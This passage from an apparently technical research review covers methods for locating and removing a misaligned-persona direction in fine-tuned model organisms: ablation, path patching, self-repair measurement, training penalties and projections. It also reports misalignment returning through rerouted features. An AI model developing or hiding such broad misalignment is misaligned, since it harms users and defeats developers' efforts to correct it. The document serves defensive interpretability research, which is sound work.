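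This does not show that a one-layer ablation would have worked as well. The largest vector subtracted was about as long as a typical residual stream vector at that layer. Ablation sets the component along v to zero, while a subtraction of that size can make it strongly negative, and later layers would then have to add much more to restore the behaviour.

| Experiment | Deletion | Before | After | Share removed |
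|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soligo's organism, as Nadaf recounts it | One direction, layer 24 | 17% | 4% | 76% |
| The same organism | One direction, every layer | 17% | 0.25% | 99% |
| Drake and Eberstadt | One direction, peak band | 21.4% | 9.8% | 54% |
| The same organism | One direction, every layer | 21.4% | 3.1%, with less coherent answers | 86% |
| Nadaf | Up to four directions, three layers | 27.9% | 17.7% | 36% |
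| Jalal-Kamali (evasion, both halves) | One direction, 80 layers | 44 of 100 | 14 of 100 | 68% |

### What the gap between one layer and every layer measures

In both model organisms where researchers tried removing the direction at fewer layers and at more layers, removing it at more layers left less misalignment. The linear sketch in the previous section shows why this difference should not be called self-repair.

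In that sketch, deleting v at layer L alone leaves w0, the baseline that the later layers write in every run, and deleting it at every layer leaves 0. The gap between the two results is therefore w0, which does not depend on γ, the later layers' response to the signal. Two organisms could show the same gap even if the later layers responded strongly in one and not at all in the other.

The gap is therefore evidence that later layers write along v, but they may do so in every run, with or without the edit. Patrawala and colleagues saw corrections between layers several times on nearly every token in unedited models, so some later writing is expected.

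Nadaf's account of Soligo's work suggests how this could happen in a misaligned model. In a model organism with a very small adapter, the vector that the adapter wrote into the stream was almost perpendicular to the trait direction (cosine 0.04). The corresponding activation differences converged downstream, reaching a cosine of 0.42 by layer 40, so later layers apparently turned the adapter's output into something closer to the trait direction. Deleting v straight after such an adapter would leave nearly all of its output in place. Later layers could then convert that output as usual, and the trait signal would return without any layer responding to the deletion.

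In the published comparisons, deleting v at every layer also deletes it before layer L, where attention heads may have read it at one token and used it at another. Part of the gap between single-layer and every-layer deletion may therefore come from blocking this earlier use, not from stopping later layers from writing v. A cleaner comparison would delete v only at layer L in one run, and at layer L and every later layer in the other. The two runs would be identical up to layer L, so any difference would have to come from the deletions after it.

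Misalignment rates need not be proportional to the size of the component along the removed direction. After the one-layer deletion, the rate was 4%, about a quarter of the original 17%, but later layers could have restored more or less than a quarter of the component. If misaligned answers appear only once the component passes some threshold, much of it could return with little effect on the rate.

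To measure self-repair along v directly, a researcher would run the model twice over the same prewritten answers, once normally and once with v deleted at layer L. In each run, they would take the dot product of v with what the attention heads and MLP add to the residual stream at each later layer, then sum the results. The self-repair along v is the sum from the ablated run minus the sum from the normal run. The answers have to be prewritten because freely generated ones soon diverge, and the later layers would then be responding to different words.

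No published study appears to have measured this along a misaligned-persona direction. The closest is the true/false experiment by Ahmad and colleagues, whose results also suggest that a single counterweight may respond to many earlier components at once. If so, deleting v from the whole stream could produce more compensation than their experiments did, because it removes what every earlier component has written along v rather than only the contribution of a neuron or two. This is an untested guess.

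### What every-layer ablation cannot show

Deleting v at every layer stops later layers from restoring the signal along v, but it doesn't show which layer wrote the signal. If the misbehaviour stops, the signal could have come from layer 5 or layer 50. Starting the deletions at different layers helps show where the model uses the signal, which may be far from where it writes it. If deleting v from layer 40 onwards works as well as deleting it from layer 1, then nothing the earlier layers did with v was enough to sustain the misbehaviour. To find which component wrote the signal, a researcher has to remove v from one component's output at a time and leave what the others wrote along v, although later components can compensate for that edit too.

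Even if deleting v stops the behaviour, other directions may also be involved. A trait might need two signals at once, one along v and one along some direction u, so that deleting either stops the behaviour. Deleting v also removes part of any direction that is not perpendicular to it. A direction with a cosine of 0.5 to v loses a quarter of its signal, which may be enough to weaken a behaviour that mostly depends on that direction. According to Nadaf, Soligo's team cautioned that the success of a single direction does not rule out a more complex representation with several dimensions.

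Finally, the edit moves activations away from their normal values at every layer, since a component of zero along the direction can be far outside the range that even aligned answers produce. This may be one reason why Drake and Eberstadt's model gave less coherent answers when they deleted the direction at every layer, although they did not test the cause.

A gentler edit would replace the component with its usual value on aligned answers:

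h ← h − (h·v − m)v

where m is the average of h·v over aligned answers at that layer. As with ordinary ablation, the component is the same for every input, so later layers can't use it to tell one persona from another. If the gentler edit removed as much misalignment as full deletion and left the answers coherent, the loss of coherence would probably be a side effect of the zero value. If it removed much less, part of the drop under full deletion probably came from pushing the model past its aligned state.

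## Using path patching to separate a component's own effect from later compensation

An ordinary ablation gives one number that combines the deleted signal's own effect with later layers' response to its loss. Path patching separates the two by holding later components at stored values while deleting the signal, then releasing them a few at a time. Haseeb and Tahir patched attention heads in three misaligned models but left later components free to respond.

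### Activation patching

Activation patching needs two runs. The researcher stores a component's activation from one run and uses it to replace the same component's activation in the second. The second run then continues as usual, and the change in the score is the component's effect. The two runs may use different prompts, such as the same sentence with different names. With a model organism, they can use the same prompt in two models, the organism and the model it was fine-tuned from. Fine-tuning doesn't change the network's shape, so an activation from one model fits into the other.

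Patching a component's activation from the original model into the organism tests whether the misbehaviour depends on what that component learned. Patching in the other direction tests whether the component can produce some of the misbehaviour without the rest of the fine-tuning. The two tests can give different results when one component compensates for another.

Either way, later components respond to the change, so activation patching measures a total effect.

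### The path-patching procedure

Wang and colleagues introduced path patching to trace the indirect-object circuit in GPT-2 Small. In each experiment, the researcher changes the output of one head, called the sender, and lets the change reach one or more chosen places, called receivers.

1. Run the model on the original prompt and on an altered one, and store all activations from both.
2. Start a new run on the original prompt. Give the sender its output from the altered prompt, and hold every other attention head at its stored output from the original prompt.
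3. Let the MLPs and the normalisation recompute, and record what each receiver would now get or compute.
4. Run the original prompt once more with only the receivers set to their recorded values.
5. Let everything after the receivers respond, and measure the change in the score.

Path patching measures the sender's direct effect when the receiver is the final residual stream, because no other head can pass the change on. If the receivers are heads, it measures the sender's effect through those heads.

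The word "direct" is slightly misleading, because this version of path patching freezes the attention heads but not the MLPs. If a late MLP stops opposing the sender, the method counts that change as part of the sender's own effect. Such MLPs supplied almost all the repair that McGrath and colleagues measured at layer 23 of their model, and this method would have hidden it. Measuring self-repair therefore requires freezing the MLPs as well as the heads.

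Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues (2023), in *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching*, extended the method to any set of routes through a network. They write the network out so that every route from input to output gets its own copy of the input. A network with two layer functions, f₀ and f₁, computes

y = f₁(f₀(x) + x) + f₀(x) + x

The input x occurs four times, once for each route, and changing one copy affects only that route.

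Suppose f₀(x) = 4x, f₁(a) = −0.5a and x = 1. Then f₀ writes 4, f₁ reads 5 and writes −2.5, and the output is 2.5. Setting x to 0 only on the route from f₀ straight to the output lowers the result by 4, to −1.5. Setting it to 0 only on the route through f₀ and then f₁ raises the result by 2, to 4.5, because f₁ then reads 1 and writes −0.5. Setting it to 0 on both routes gives 0.5. Ablating f₀ therefore has a direct effect of −4 and a later compensating effect of +2, but an ordinary ablation would measure only the total of −2.

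The number of routes doubles with each added layer function, so a full search is impossible in a large model. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues instead have the researcher list the routes that matter, feed a different input to all the others, and measure how far the output moves. When they tested a standard account of how a two-layer model continues repeated text, the listed routes explained 28.2% of the effect, and adding some overlooked ones raised this to 48.6%. The result also depends on whether the replacement input is unrelated text, an edited prompt, an average or zeros, because each removes different information.

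### Self-repair as the gap between two runs

For a trait direction, the sender is the deletion of v after layer L. The researcher stores the output of every later attention layer and MLP in the normal run, then deletes v twice, once with those outputs free and once with them frozen. If Y is the score,

self-repair = Y(v deleted, later components free) − Y(v deleted, later components frozen)

In the earlier example, the margin was 3 with later components frozen and 6 with them free, so self-repair is 6 − 3 = 3. Subtracting the normal score from both terms turns the formula into total effect minus direct effect, which is Rushing and Nanda's definition for single heads. The formula gives 3 − (−1) = 4 for the component along v in the earlier linear sketch.

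Another run measures how much of the repair comes from normalisation. Rushing and Nanda froze every later component but let the final normalisation recompute its scale factor. If that run gave 3.4 in the same example, rescaling would account for 0.4 of the repair and changes in later components' outputs for the other 2.6.

The gap is a net figure, which is a serious problem for personas. Some later components depend on the trait signal and contribute less to the misaligned answer without it, and these losses offset any repair. Suppose an organism's margin is 0.30. Deleting v with everything frozen might leave 0.29, because a persona signal favours no particular word, while the free run falls to 0.10. The gap is then −0.19 and shows no sign of repair, even if one layer adds 0.05 while others lose 0.24.

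Measuring the component along v at a later layer, instead of the margin, avoids most of this because it shows whether the signal itself returns. This measurement misses repair through other directions, so it can supplement the margin but not replace it.

Freezing also creates a state that no prompt produces, because it puts later outputs from a run that contained the signal into a stream without it. A released layer that reads this mixture may respond to the unusual combination. One check is to repeat the test with the partial removal described earlier and see whether the response shrinks roughly in proportion.

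### Releasing later layers one at a time

To find where the repair happens, the researcher starts from the frozen run and unfreezes one layer. Suppose the deletion removes 10 units along v, layer 20 writes back 0.3 units for each unit missing from its input, and layer 22 writes back 0.2.

| Later layers left free | Restored along v |
|---|---|
| None | 0 |
| Layer 20 | 3 |
| Layer 22 | 2 |
| Both | 4.4 |

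With both layers free, layer 20 restores 3 units and layer 22 restores 1.4 of the 7 still missing, for a total of 4.4. The results from freeing each layer alone add up to 5, which is more than that total. Starting from the run with both free, freezing layer 20 reduces the total by 2.4 and freezing layer 22 reduces it by 1.4, which add up to only 3.8. Freeing the layers cumulatively in order of depth gives 3 and then 1.4, which add up to the correct total, but this method attributes all the repair the two layers share to layer 20.

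Gong and colleagues work from the free run. Their measure of the repair done by a component u, after the removal of a set S, is

repair(u) = score(S removed) − score(S removed, u held at its normal output)

In GPT-2 Small, freezing the eight heads ranked highest by the experiment's own search lowered the logit difference by 0.90. Freezing the eight documented backup heads lowered it by only 0.57, so the search found heads outside the published list that contribute to repair. Freezing eight random heads lowered it by 0.27, with a wide spread.

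For other groups of heads, the ranking and this freezing measure agreed in direction in 11 of 12 tests, but their average rank correlation was only 0.12. The ranking is good for drawing up a shortlist, but freezing is still needed to confirm it.

When one layer stands out, the researcher can repeat the procedure on its heads and neurons. The researcher should then keep each token's results separate, because Rushing and Nanda found that the neurons that contribute most to self-repair differ from token to token.

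### Finding backups by removing components together

Releasing layers works once the researcher knows what to delete. A search for the components that carry a trait usually removes one at a time, and this misses backups. For two components A and B,

interaction = drop(A and B removed) − drop(A removed) − drop(B removed)

where each drop is the fall from the normal score.

| Removed | Score if B backs up A | Score if A feeds B |
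|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 10 | 10 |
| A | 9 | 4 |
| B | 10 | 4 |
| A and B | 4 | 4 |
| Interaction | 6 − 1 − 0 = 5 | 6 − 6 − 6 = −6 |

Removing components one at a time makes the backup pair look almost irrelevant, but the model loses 6 points without the pair. In GPT-2 Small, Gong and colleagues found that removing the three name movers and the eight backups together did 1.9 times the total damage of removing each one separately.

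Testing pairs of heads can miss a backup that responds only when all three name movers are removed, because every pair involving it has an interaction of zero. GPT-2 Small's 144 heads make 10,296 pairs and 487,344 triples, and larger models have far more. Gong and colleagues avoid testing every combination by choosing a known set of heads and testing every other head with and without that set removed. The method therefore requires the set to be identified beforehand. For the three name movers and the other 141 heads, it takes 284 runs, and the difference between each candidate's effect with and without the set includes its interactions of every order with the set.

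Wang and colleagues found the backups in a similar way. They used path patching to identify the name movers in the intact model, then removed those heads and repeated the path patching. They also proposed a test of completeness. If a circuit is complete, removing any group of its heads from both the circuit and the whole model should leave the two with similar scores. Their circuit passed for random groups and whole classes of heads. But when they searched for the worst groups, they found gaps of up to 3.09, or 87% of the model's logit difference, which means even this closely studied circuit leaves out much of what the model can fall back on.

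Attribution patching is a faster search that estimates each component's effect by multiplying the change in the component's activation by the gradient of the score, for all components at once. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) found in *AtP* that it can miss components whose direct and indirect effects nearly cancel, as can happen when later layers oppose a component. Suppose a component has a direct effect of 5 and an indirect effect of −4.5, for a total of 0.5. If the gradient overstates the indirect effect by 10%, the estimated total is 0.05, a tenth of the real value.

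Their correction, GradDrop, repeats the estimate once for each layer with the gradient through that layer set to zero, which is equivalent to holding the layer at its normal output. It then averages the absolute values of the estimates. Two of the worst misses that GradDrop repaired in a 12-billion-parameter Pythia model were neurons with direct effects 5 and 12 times their total effects. The correction helps less when results are averaged over many prompts, because the cancellation tends to differ between prompts.

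GradDrop still aims to reproduce the result of patching one component at a time. Kramár and colleagues acknowledge that this target gives too little weight to components that later ones compensate for. Gong and colleagues found that GradDrop, the best intact-model score in their comparison, ranked a known backup above another head only 67% of the time. Taking the same kind of gradient estimate before and after removing the name movers raised the figure to 94%. So most of the failure came from looking only at the intact model, and gradients were good enough once the search compared both states.

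The components that carry a trait signal may need to be removed together for another reason. In the models where a pair of neurons carried the true/false verdict, Ahmad and colleagues changed the two neurons separately and together. Changing both moved the later units more than changing either one alone, and for small changes the effect was larger than the sum of the two separate effects. When they changed only one neuron, the other still carried part of the signal. A persona written by many heads could behave the same way, so removing one head would cause little compensation.

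### Tracing heads in three misaligned models

Haseeb and Tahir traced attention heads in their medical, financial and sports model organisms, all made from the same 3-billion-parameter Qwen model. They split 69 prompts into 50 for estimating directions and ranking heads, ten for checks and nine for the final tests.

The researchers first chose a layer at which to measure the trait. At each of the 36 layers, they compared the original model's residual stream with the organism's to measure how much further the organism's pointed along the misalignment direction. Layer 23, counting from zero, had the largest shift for the medical and financial organisms, and its shift for the sports organism was 0.0001 below the largest. Adding the direction at layer 23 also made all three organisms more misaligned. For the medical organism, misaligned answers rose from 12 of 20 to 17 of 20. The researchers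 claim only that this layer is a good place to measure misalignment, not that misalignment begins there.

They then patched heads into the original model one by one. For each of the 368 heads before layer 23, they ran the original and the organism on the same prompt and replaced the head's output in the original with the organism's, at every prompt token. The head's score was

R = cos(h_patched, v) − cos(h_original, v)

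where h is the residual stream at layer 23 on the last prompt token. A positive R means that the head moved the original model towards the organism's trait direction.

Heads 1 and 4 of layer 21 and head 3 of layer 18 ranked in the top five for all three organisms. Three random lists of five would share about 0.001 heads on average, so chance does not explain the overlap. It may partly reflect the organisms' common starting model and the use of answers from the medical organism to estimate all three directions.

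Patching an organism's five best heads into the original model simultaneously closed about 22% of the gap along the trait direction for the medical organism, 48% for the financial one and 52% for the sports one, measured by the average shift on the ten check prompts. Patching five random heads from the same layers closed far less of the gap.

The main test ran in the opposite direction. While each organism wrote answers freely, Haseeb and Tahir replaced the outputs of its five heads with those of the original model reading the same text. Each condition had 144 answers, 16 for each of the nine test prompts.

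| Organism | Misaligned, no change | Five traced heads replaced | Five random heads replaced | Coherent answers, before and after tracing-based replacement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical | 38.9% | 22.9% | 33.5% | 109 and 115 of 144 |
| Financial | 50.7% | 12.5% | 55.3% | 118 and 132 of 144 |
| Sports | 41.7% | 11.1% | 42.6% | 113 and 132 of 144 |

The figures for random heads are averages over ten random sets, each with the same number of heads in each layer as the traced set. In every organism, the traced set reduced misalignment more than any of the ten. Coherence did not fall, so incoherent answers do not explain the drop in misalignment. The medical result is the weakest. Its five heads had closed the smallest share of the gap, and the 95% interval for their advantage over random heads runs from 1.7 to 20.2 percentage points. The test used only nine prompts, so the exact sizes of all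 three effects are uncertain, but the financial and sports drops are too large to dismiss.

The three shared heads were also partly interchangeable between organisms. On prewritten answers, replacing one organism's outputs at these heads with another's recovered, on average, between 59% and 119% of the heads' usual effect.

### What the head-tracing study leaves open

Every patch in the study is an activation patch that lets later layers recompute. The layer 18 head's score therefore includes the responses of layers 19 to 23, including those of both layer 21 heads. The layer 18 head may write along v itself, or it may work mainly by changing the input to the layer 21 heads. Path patching with the layer 21 heads as receivers would distinguish these cases. A head that writes strongly along v would also rank low if later components counteracted it before layer 23. Because the search tested heads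 one at a time, it could also have missed backup heads.

In the medical organism, replacing five heads left more than half of the misalignment. The rest could come from other heads, from the MLPs, which the fine-tuning had also altered, or from later components compensating for the replacement. Repeating the replacement with the later components' outputs frozen would measure how much comes from compensation.

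Freezing is awkward when the model generates its own text, because that text soon differs from the text in the stored run. Scoring prewritten answers with the fixed-answer margin avoids this problem. Freezing during free generation is possible in principle if the unedited organism is also run on the new text to supply fresh values at each token, much as the original model did in Haseeb and Tahir's replacement test.

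The margin is useful for comparing runs of one organism, but it is a poor predictor of how often that organism will misbehave. On the nine test prompts, all three organisms had average margins within about 0.02 of zero, although 39% to 51% of their free answers were misaligned. Replacing the three shared heads lowered the margins by only 0.06 to 0.12, but these are averages per token, so a change of 0.1 adds up to 10 units of log-probability over a 100-token answer.

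### The dispute over patching a single direction

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) argue in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* that patching or deleting one direction can change behaviour through a dormant pathway, one that carries nothing in normal use. Patching a whole head does not raise this problem.

Their toy network turns an input x into three hidden values, (x, 0, x), and outputs 0 times the first plus 2 times the second plus 1 times the third. The output normally equals x and comes entirely from the third value. Patching from an input of 5 into an input of 1 along the direction (1, 1, 0)/√2 leaves the third value alone but changes the hidden values to (3, 2, 1), so the output becomes 4 + 1 = 5. The patch picks up the difference between the inputs from the first value, which the output ignores, and uses it to change the second value, which is otherwise always 0. The result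 could therefore be mistaken for evidence that the network normally represents its input along this direction and uses it to produce the output.

Directional ablation can fail in the same way. Deleting (1, 1, 0)/√2 from (x, 0, x) leaves (x/2, −x/2, x). The output is then −x + x = 0, so the behaviour disappears even though the third coordinate, which carries it, is unchanged.

Makelov and colleagues found a real case of this problem in GPT-2 Small, in the hidden activations of one MLP layer. They measured how much of the logit difference each patch removed. Patching the whole layer removed −8%, so it slightly helped the right answer, while patching one direction trained to have an effect removed 46.7%. When they dropped the part of the direction that the layer's output weights map to zero, the figure fell to 13.5%. The figure for a trained direction in the residual stream fell much less, from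 140.7% to 127.5%. They conclude that residual-stream directions are less prone to the problem, which is reassuring for trait directions.

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) reject the label "illusion" and regard what it describes as ordinary facts about how networks spread information over many units. They point out that in the toy network, even the direction (0, 0, 1), which Makelov and colleagues accept as genuine, fails the test of dropping the ignored part, because patching from 5 into 1 then gives 1.8 instead of 5.

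That calculation leaves the remaining vector at its shortened length. Patching along the line it spans requires rescaling it to unit length, and the result is then 5, the same as for the supposedly illusory direction. The test cannot separate the two cases in the toy network because the network has a single output, so its output weights respond to only one direction.

Wu and colleagues also doubt the evidence from GPT-2, because the MLP direction changed the model's preferred name in at most 4.2% of cases. Makelov and colleagues had already argued that several components share the signal, so one of them can matter without changing the final answer.

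Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) prove in *Whose Effect Is It?* that, for small changes, the effects of patching perpendicular parts of a state add up to the effect of patching the whole. One part can therefore have a larger effect than the whole only if the rest has an opposite effect. For GPT-2, the effects of 46.7% for the direction and −8% for the whole layer imply an effect of roughly −55% for everything else in that layer.

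Much of this excess comes from how researchers find the direction. Training that keeps rewarding a larger effect selects parts of the state that the rest of the state counteracts. In one small Qwen model judging film reviews, a direction trained this way moved the answer three times as far as replacing the entire final state did. Training the direction to match the effect of replacing the whole state removed most of the excess, and this held across fourteen models.

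Trait directions usually come from a difference of means, which Tanyel and Ayvaz class among the methods that ignore the effect of the intervention. The method doesn't favour directions with inflated effects, though a particular direction can still have one. Their remedy is to patch the whole state at the same place and use the result as a reference. In a model organism, this would mean replacing the full residual stream at layer L with the original model's, then replacing only the part along the trait direction v. If replacing that part has a larger effect than replacing the full stream, the excess is little evidence of how the organism normally produces its answers.

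### An ordered test for one trait direction

The runs below test a direction v, estimated at layer L of a model organism, on pairs of prewritten answers that were not used to estimate v.

1. Run the organism normally. Store the output of every later attention layer and MLP and the final scale factor, and record the margin and the component along v at each layer.
2. Replace the whole residual stream after layer L with the original model's, then only the part along v. If neither moves the margin, this layer is a poor place to test the trait. If the part along v moves it more than the whole does, suspect an inflated effect.
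3. Delete v after layer L at every token, with later components free. This gives the total effect and shows whether the component along v returns.
4. Repeat the deletion with all later outputs and the final scale factor frozen. Step 3 minus step 4 is the net self-repair, for the margin and for the component along v separately.
5. Free only the final scale factor. The change from step 4 is the share due to normalisation.
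6. Free the later layers cumulatively in order of depth, then return to the free run and freeze each suspect alone. A layer that restores the component along v in both tests is a good candidate for the source of the repair.
7. Remove the candidate alone, v alone, and both, and compute the interaction. Extra damage from the joint removal supports the idea that the candidate backs up the deleted signal.
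8. Repeat steps 3 to 7 with control directions that carry as much signal as v but have no known link to the trait. Repair that appears equally for these is a general reaction to edits of that size.
9. Let the organism write freely under three conditions: v deleted at layer L, the same deletion with the candidate held at its normal output, and v deleted at L and every later layer. Score misalignment and coherence for each.

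In Haseeb and Tahir's model organisms, deleting the direction after layer 23 would leave 12 later layers, with 24 attention and MLP outputs to free one at a time. Freeing each output once for 50 prompts with two answers each would take 2,400 runs of a 3-billion-parameter model on short texts, which is a small experiment by current standards.

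## How misalignment returns when training or weight editing removes the direction

Self-repair happens while a model computes a single token, without changing the weights. Misalignment can also return because the weights have changed. If researchers block a feature during fine-tuning, the model can learn to use other features that do the same job, which is called rerouting. Misalignment can also remain without any recovery, when a researcher edits a finished model's weights to remove a direction but the edit misses most of what produces it.

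In all of these cases the behaviour survives a removal, but the two main training experiments below block features only during training. The researchers test the finished model with nothing blocked, so later layers have no deletion to respond to, and any misalignment comes from what the weights have learned.

### A penalty on 20 features

In *BLOCK-EM*, Muhammed Ustaomeroglu and Guannan Qu fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on bad financial advice while penalising the internal features that seemed to drive broad misalignment. They wanted the model to give bad financial advice but otherwise behave normally.

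They looked for the features with a sparse autoencoder that splits the output of layer 20 of 32 into about 131,000 features. They fine-tuned a model with no penalty, compared it with the original on 44 prompts, and selected the 250 features whose activity rose most and the 250 whose activity fell most. They then steered with each feature to test whether it could make the original model misaligned and make the fine-tuned model behave better. Finally, they ranked the best candidates by the size of these effects, allowing at most 10% incoherent answers, and kept 20.

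During the penalised training run, a frozen copy of the original model reads the same text. For a feature that rises with misalignment, the penalty at one token is

penalty = max(0, z − z₀)²

where z is the feature's activity in the model being trained and z₀ its activity in the frozen copy. For a feature that falls with misalignment, z and z₀ swap places. The method sums the penalties over the 20 features, averages them over the answer's tokens, multiplies the result by a strength λ and adds it to the ordinary training loss.

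Suppose a feature has an activity of 0.10 in the frozen copy and λ is 1,000. If training raises the activity to 0.13, the penalty is 0.0009 and the loss goes up by 0.9, but if training lowers it to 0.07, the loss does not change. Changes to features that are not on the list add no penalty in either direction.

### The result after one epoch

After one epoch (one pass through the 5,900 training examples) without the penalty, 40% of the model's answers to 29 held-out prompts were misaligned. A penalty strength of 1,000 lowered this to 21% with almost no incoherence. A strength of 100,000 lowered it to 2.8%, but 12% of the answers were incoherent.

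The 20 features came from financial advice, but they also worked on other training data. At a strength of 13,000, misalignment fell by an average of 93% across six domains, and incoherence rose by 2.7 percentage points. The models gave the bad advice or insecure code they had been trained to give about 4% less often.

Penalising 20 random features had no effect, and penalising the 20 whose activity shifted most, chosen without the steering tests, helped only partly. The penalty also worked less well when Ustaomeroglu and Qu shuffled which features it kept from rising and which it kept from falling.

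The penalty trains only the layers up to layer 20. Layers 21 to 32 learn from the ordinary loss alone, so they could learn to produce misaligned answers from what remains in layer 20's output. To prevent this, the researchers froze layers 21 to 32 and repeated the one-epoch experiment. Misalignment fell from 38% to 3%, and incoherence stayed near its unpenalised level even at a strength of 50,000. Since the unfrozen run had already reached 2.8% misalignment, the main gain was in coherence. The later layers had probably been adapting to the constraint in some harmful way, but this result alone doesn't show that they were producing misalignment despite it.

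### Misalignment returns with longer training

Misalignment gradually returned when training continued past one epoch, even under strong penalties. Ustaomeroglu and Qu most closely examined a model trained for two epochs at a penalty strength of 3,000, and about 32% of its answers were misaligned.

The penalty stayed near zero throughout, so the 20 features had not risen again on the training data. However, the penalty covers only the tokens of the bad financial advice, so its low value does not show how the features behaved on the test prompts.

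A made-up example shows how a behaviour can return while the penalty stays at zero. Suppose features a and b have the same effect on later layers, and the training loss is lowest when a + b = 1. Without a penalty, training mostly raises a, because a is easier to change. With a strong penalty on a, training raises b instead. If each epoch closes 30% of the remaining gap to 1, b reaches 0.30 after one epoch, 0.51 after two and 0.76 after four. A test after one epoch would make the penalty look fairly successful, although b was already replacing a.

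Unlike self-repair, the rise in b comes from a change in the weights, so it stays when the researcher removes the penalty.

### Where the new route runs

Ustaomeroglu and Qu consider three explanations for the return, and more than one could be true.

One possible explanation is that training changed the model's activations so much that the 20 features no longer tracked what they had at the start, in which case the penalty would have targeted the wrong thing. The researchers found that the autoencoder still reconstructed layer 20 well after extended training, and they cite earlier work in which features stayed stable through fine-tuning. This is fairly weak evidence against the explanation, because an autoencoder can reconstruct activations well even if one of its features now has a different effect on behaviour. Steering the model with the original 20 features after misalignment returned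 would be a more direct test, but the researchers reused the scores from the original selection.

Another explanation is a downstream bypass, in which layers 21 to 32 learn to produce misaligned answers from activations the penalty doesn't cover. To test this, the researchers repeated the extended training with those layers frozen. Misalignment still returned, so its return doesn't require changes in those layers, although such changes may have contributed when the layers weren't frozen.

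The third explanation is that training produced misalignment through other features at layer 20 or earlier. The main evidence is the patching test described earlier, in which replacing each generated token's layer-20 state with the original model's cut misaligned answers from about 32% to none, with no incoherent answers and 2% refusals. Layers 21 to 32 kept their fine-tuned weights, so those layers do not produce misalignment when they receive the original model's layer-20 state.

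The patch alone can't rule out a downstream bypass, because replacing the whole state at layer 20 would also remove any faint signal that the later layers had learned to amplify. The case for new features at or before layer 20 depends on both the patch and the freezing test, which shows that misalignment can return even when the later layers aren't trained.

After misalignment re-emerged, a search of the model found 20 more features at layer 20 that could steer misalignment. Each feature's score was the misalignment it could cause in the original model plus the amount it could remove from a misaligned one. The new features averaged 14 percentage points and the original ones 24, so the new route to misalignment may depend on weaker features.

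Penalising 100 features from both searches kept misalignment lower throughout extended training. This fits the third explanation, but the comparison changed the number of features as well as their source. In the shorter runs, larger sets generally blocked more misalignment, and at equal size no source was clearly better. A fairer comparison would use 100 features from the first search alone.

Together, the tests favour new features at or before layer 20 over a downstream bypass. Nadaf also recounts that when Runjin Chen and colleagues (2025) penalised changes along a single trait direction during training, the penalty failed because the model came to represent the trait along other directions.

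### Projecting the subspace out throughout training

A penalty discourages a model from using a direction, while a projection prevents it from doing so at the layers where researchers apply it. Nadaf fine-tuned Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on risky financial advice and removed the persona subspace from the activations at layers 18, 24 and 30 on every forward pass during training. The projection also blocks gradients along those directions, so earlier layers are not trained to write to the subspace at those layers. Nadaf switched the projection off before testing.

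Ordinary fine-tuning gave 27.7% misaligned answers. When Nadaf projected out the persona subspace, none of 2,100 answers from three training runs was misaligned, and average coherence rose from 86 to 96 out of 100. Projecting out a random subspace of the same size left the rate at 27.5%. The rate was still 0.0% when Nadaf removed the persona subspace's overlap with the assistant direction before the projection.

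Unlike the penalty, the projection still worked after a second epoch. The rate was 0.024%, compared with 25.3% for two epochs of ordinary fine-tuning.

But the projection also removed the behaviour that the training data taught. After ordinary fine-tuning, the model gave bad advice in 90% of the scored answers on its training topic. After training with the projection, it gave none, although Nadaf had set five percentage points as the largest acceptable drop. The rates on the training topic and elsewhere are not independent, because both come from the judge's alignment score, with a cut-off of 50 for the training topic and 30 elsewhere. Anything that makes all answers more aligned will lower both.

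The projection may therefore have prevented the model from representing a bad adviser at all, rather than stopping a bad financial adviser from becoming broadly misaligned. Nadaf did not test whether the model could still write as a bad character when asked. The model may also have learned to give bad advice only when the subspace is missing, as it always was during training. Testing the finished model with the projection on would check this, but Nadaf tested it only with the projection off.

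This makes the comparison with *BLOCK-EM* uneven. The penalised Llama model kept giving bad financial advice, and broad misalignment returned with further training. The projected Qwen model neither gave bad financial advice nor became broadly misaligned again. If it never learned the bad advice, two epochs without misalignment are weak evidence about whether misalignment would return by another route in a model that had learned it.

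Drake and Eberstadt report a case in which the model mostly kept the narrow behaviour it was trained on. They fine-tuned a low-rank adapter for Qwen2.5-32B on insecure code while projecting a single persona direction out of a band of late layers. Tested without the projection, the model gave 1.6% misaligned answers, compared with 4.4% after training with a random direction projected out and 4.75% after ordinary training. Of its coherent code answers, 8.0% were insecure, compared with 10.4% for the random control. Each condition had only one training run, and the misalignment rate was low even after ordinary training. Still, projection can reduce broad misalignment without eliminating the narrow behaviour, at least when the narrow task is writing code.

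### Filtering the weight gradient instead

Nadaf also tried keeping the persona subspace out of the weight updates. This experiment trained only two matrices per layer, the ones that write the attention and MLP outputs into the residual stream. A gradient gives the direction in which each training step changes the weights. At every step, Nadaf removed the part that would have made these matrices write along the subspace:

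G ← G − UUᵀG

where G is the gradient and the columns of U span the subspace. Because this training setup changes fewer matrices, it needs its own unfiltered control.

| What training could not use | Misaligned answers | Bad advice on the training topic |
|---|---|---|
| No restriction, full adapter | 27.7% | 90.2% |
| Persona subspace in the activations | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Random subspace in the activations | 27.5% | 89.4% |
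| No restriction, output matrices only | 26.7% | 80.1% |
| Persona part of the gradient | 26.6% | 81.9% |
| Everything except the persona part of the gradient | 11.5% | 50.7% |

Filtering the gradient made no difference to either behaviour, probably because a weight update can increase the signal along a direction without writing along it. Suppose fine-tuning makes an early layer write 8 units of a new signal e that is perpendicular to the persona direction. If a later layer's original weights turn each unit of e into half a unit along the persona direction, that layer now adds 4 units of persona signal. No update has written along the persona direction, so the filter has nothing to remove. The activation projection would remove those 4 units when they reached layer 18, 24 or 30, regardless of which weights produced them. The small adapter that Soligo's team studied raised the misalignment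 signal in a similar indirect way.

Restricting weight updates could still work for some choices of direction. In another experiment, Nadaf collected eight output directions along which three published misaligned models had changed their weights. In an unrestricted fine-tune, 17% of the weight update's squared length lay in these directions, compared with 0.16% expected by chance. The choice of directions clearly matters, because blocking these lowered the misalignment margin by 0.54 units of log-probability, while blocking random directions lowered it by 0.15. But the rate of misaligned answers fell only from 22.6% to 20.9%, and as a side effect, the model's preference for writing convincing bad characters when asked fell by almost two thirds.

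### Editing the weights of a finished model

A developer may notice the problem only after training and then want to edit the direction out of the weights. Nadaf tried three such edits and scored each with log-probability margins, without generating any answers.

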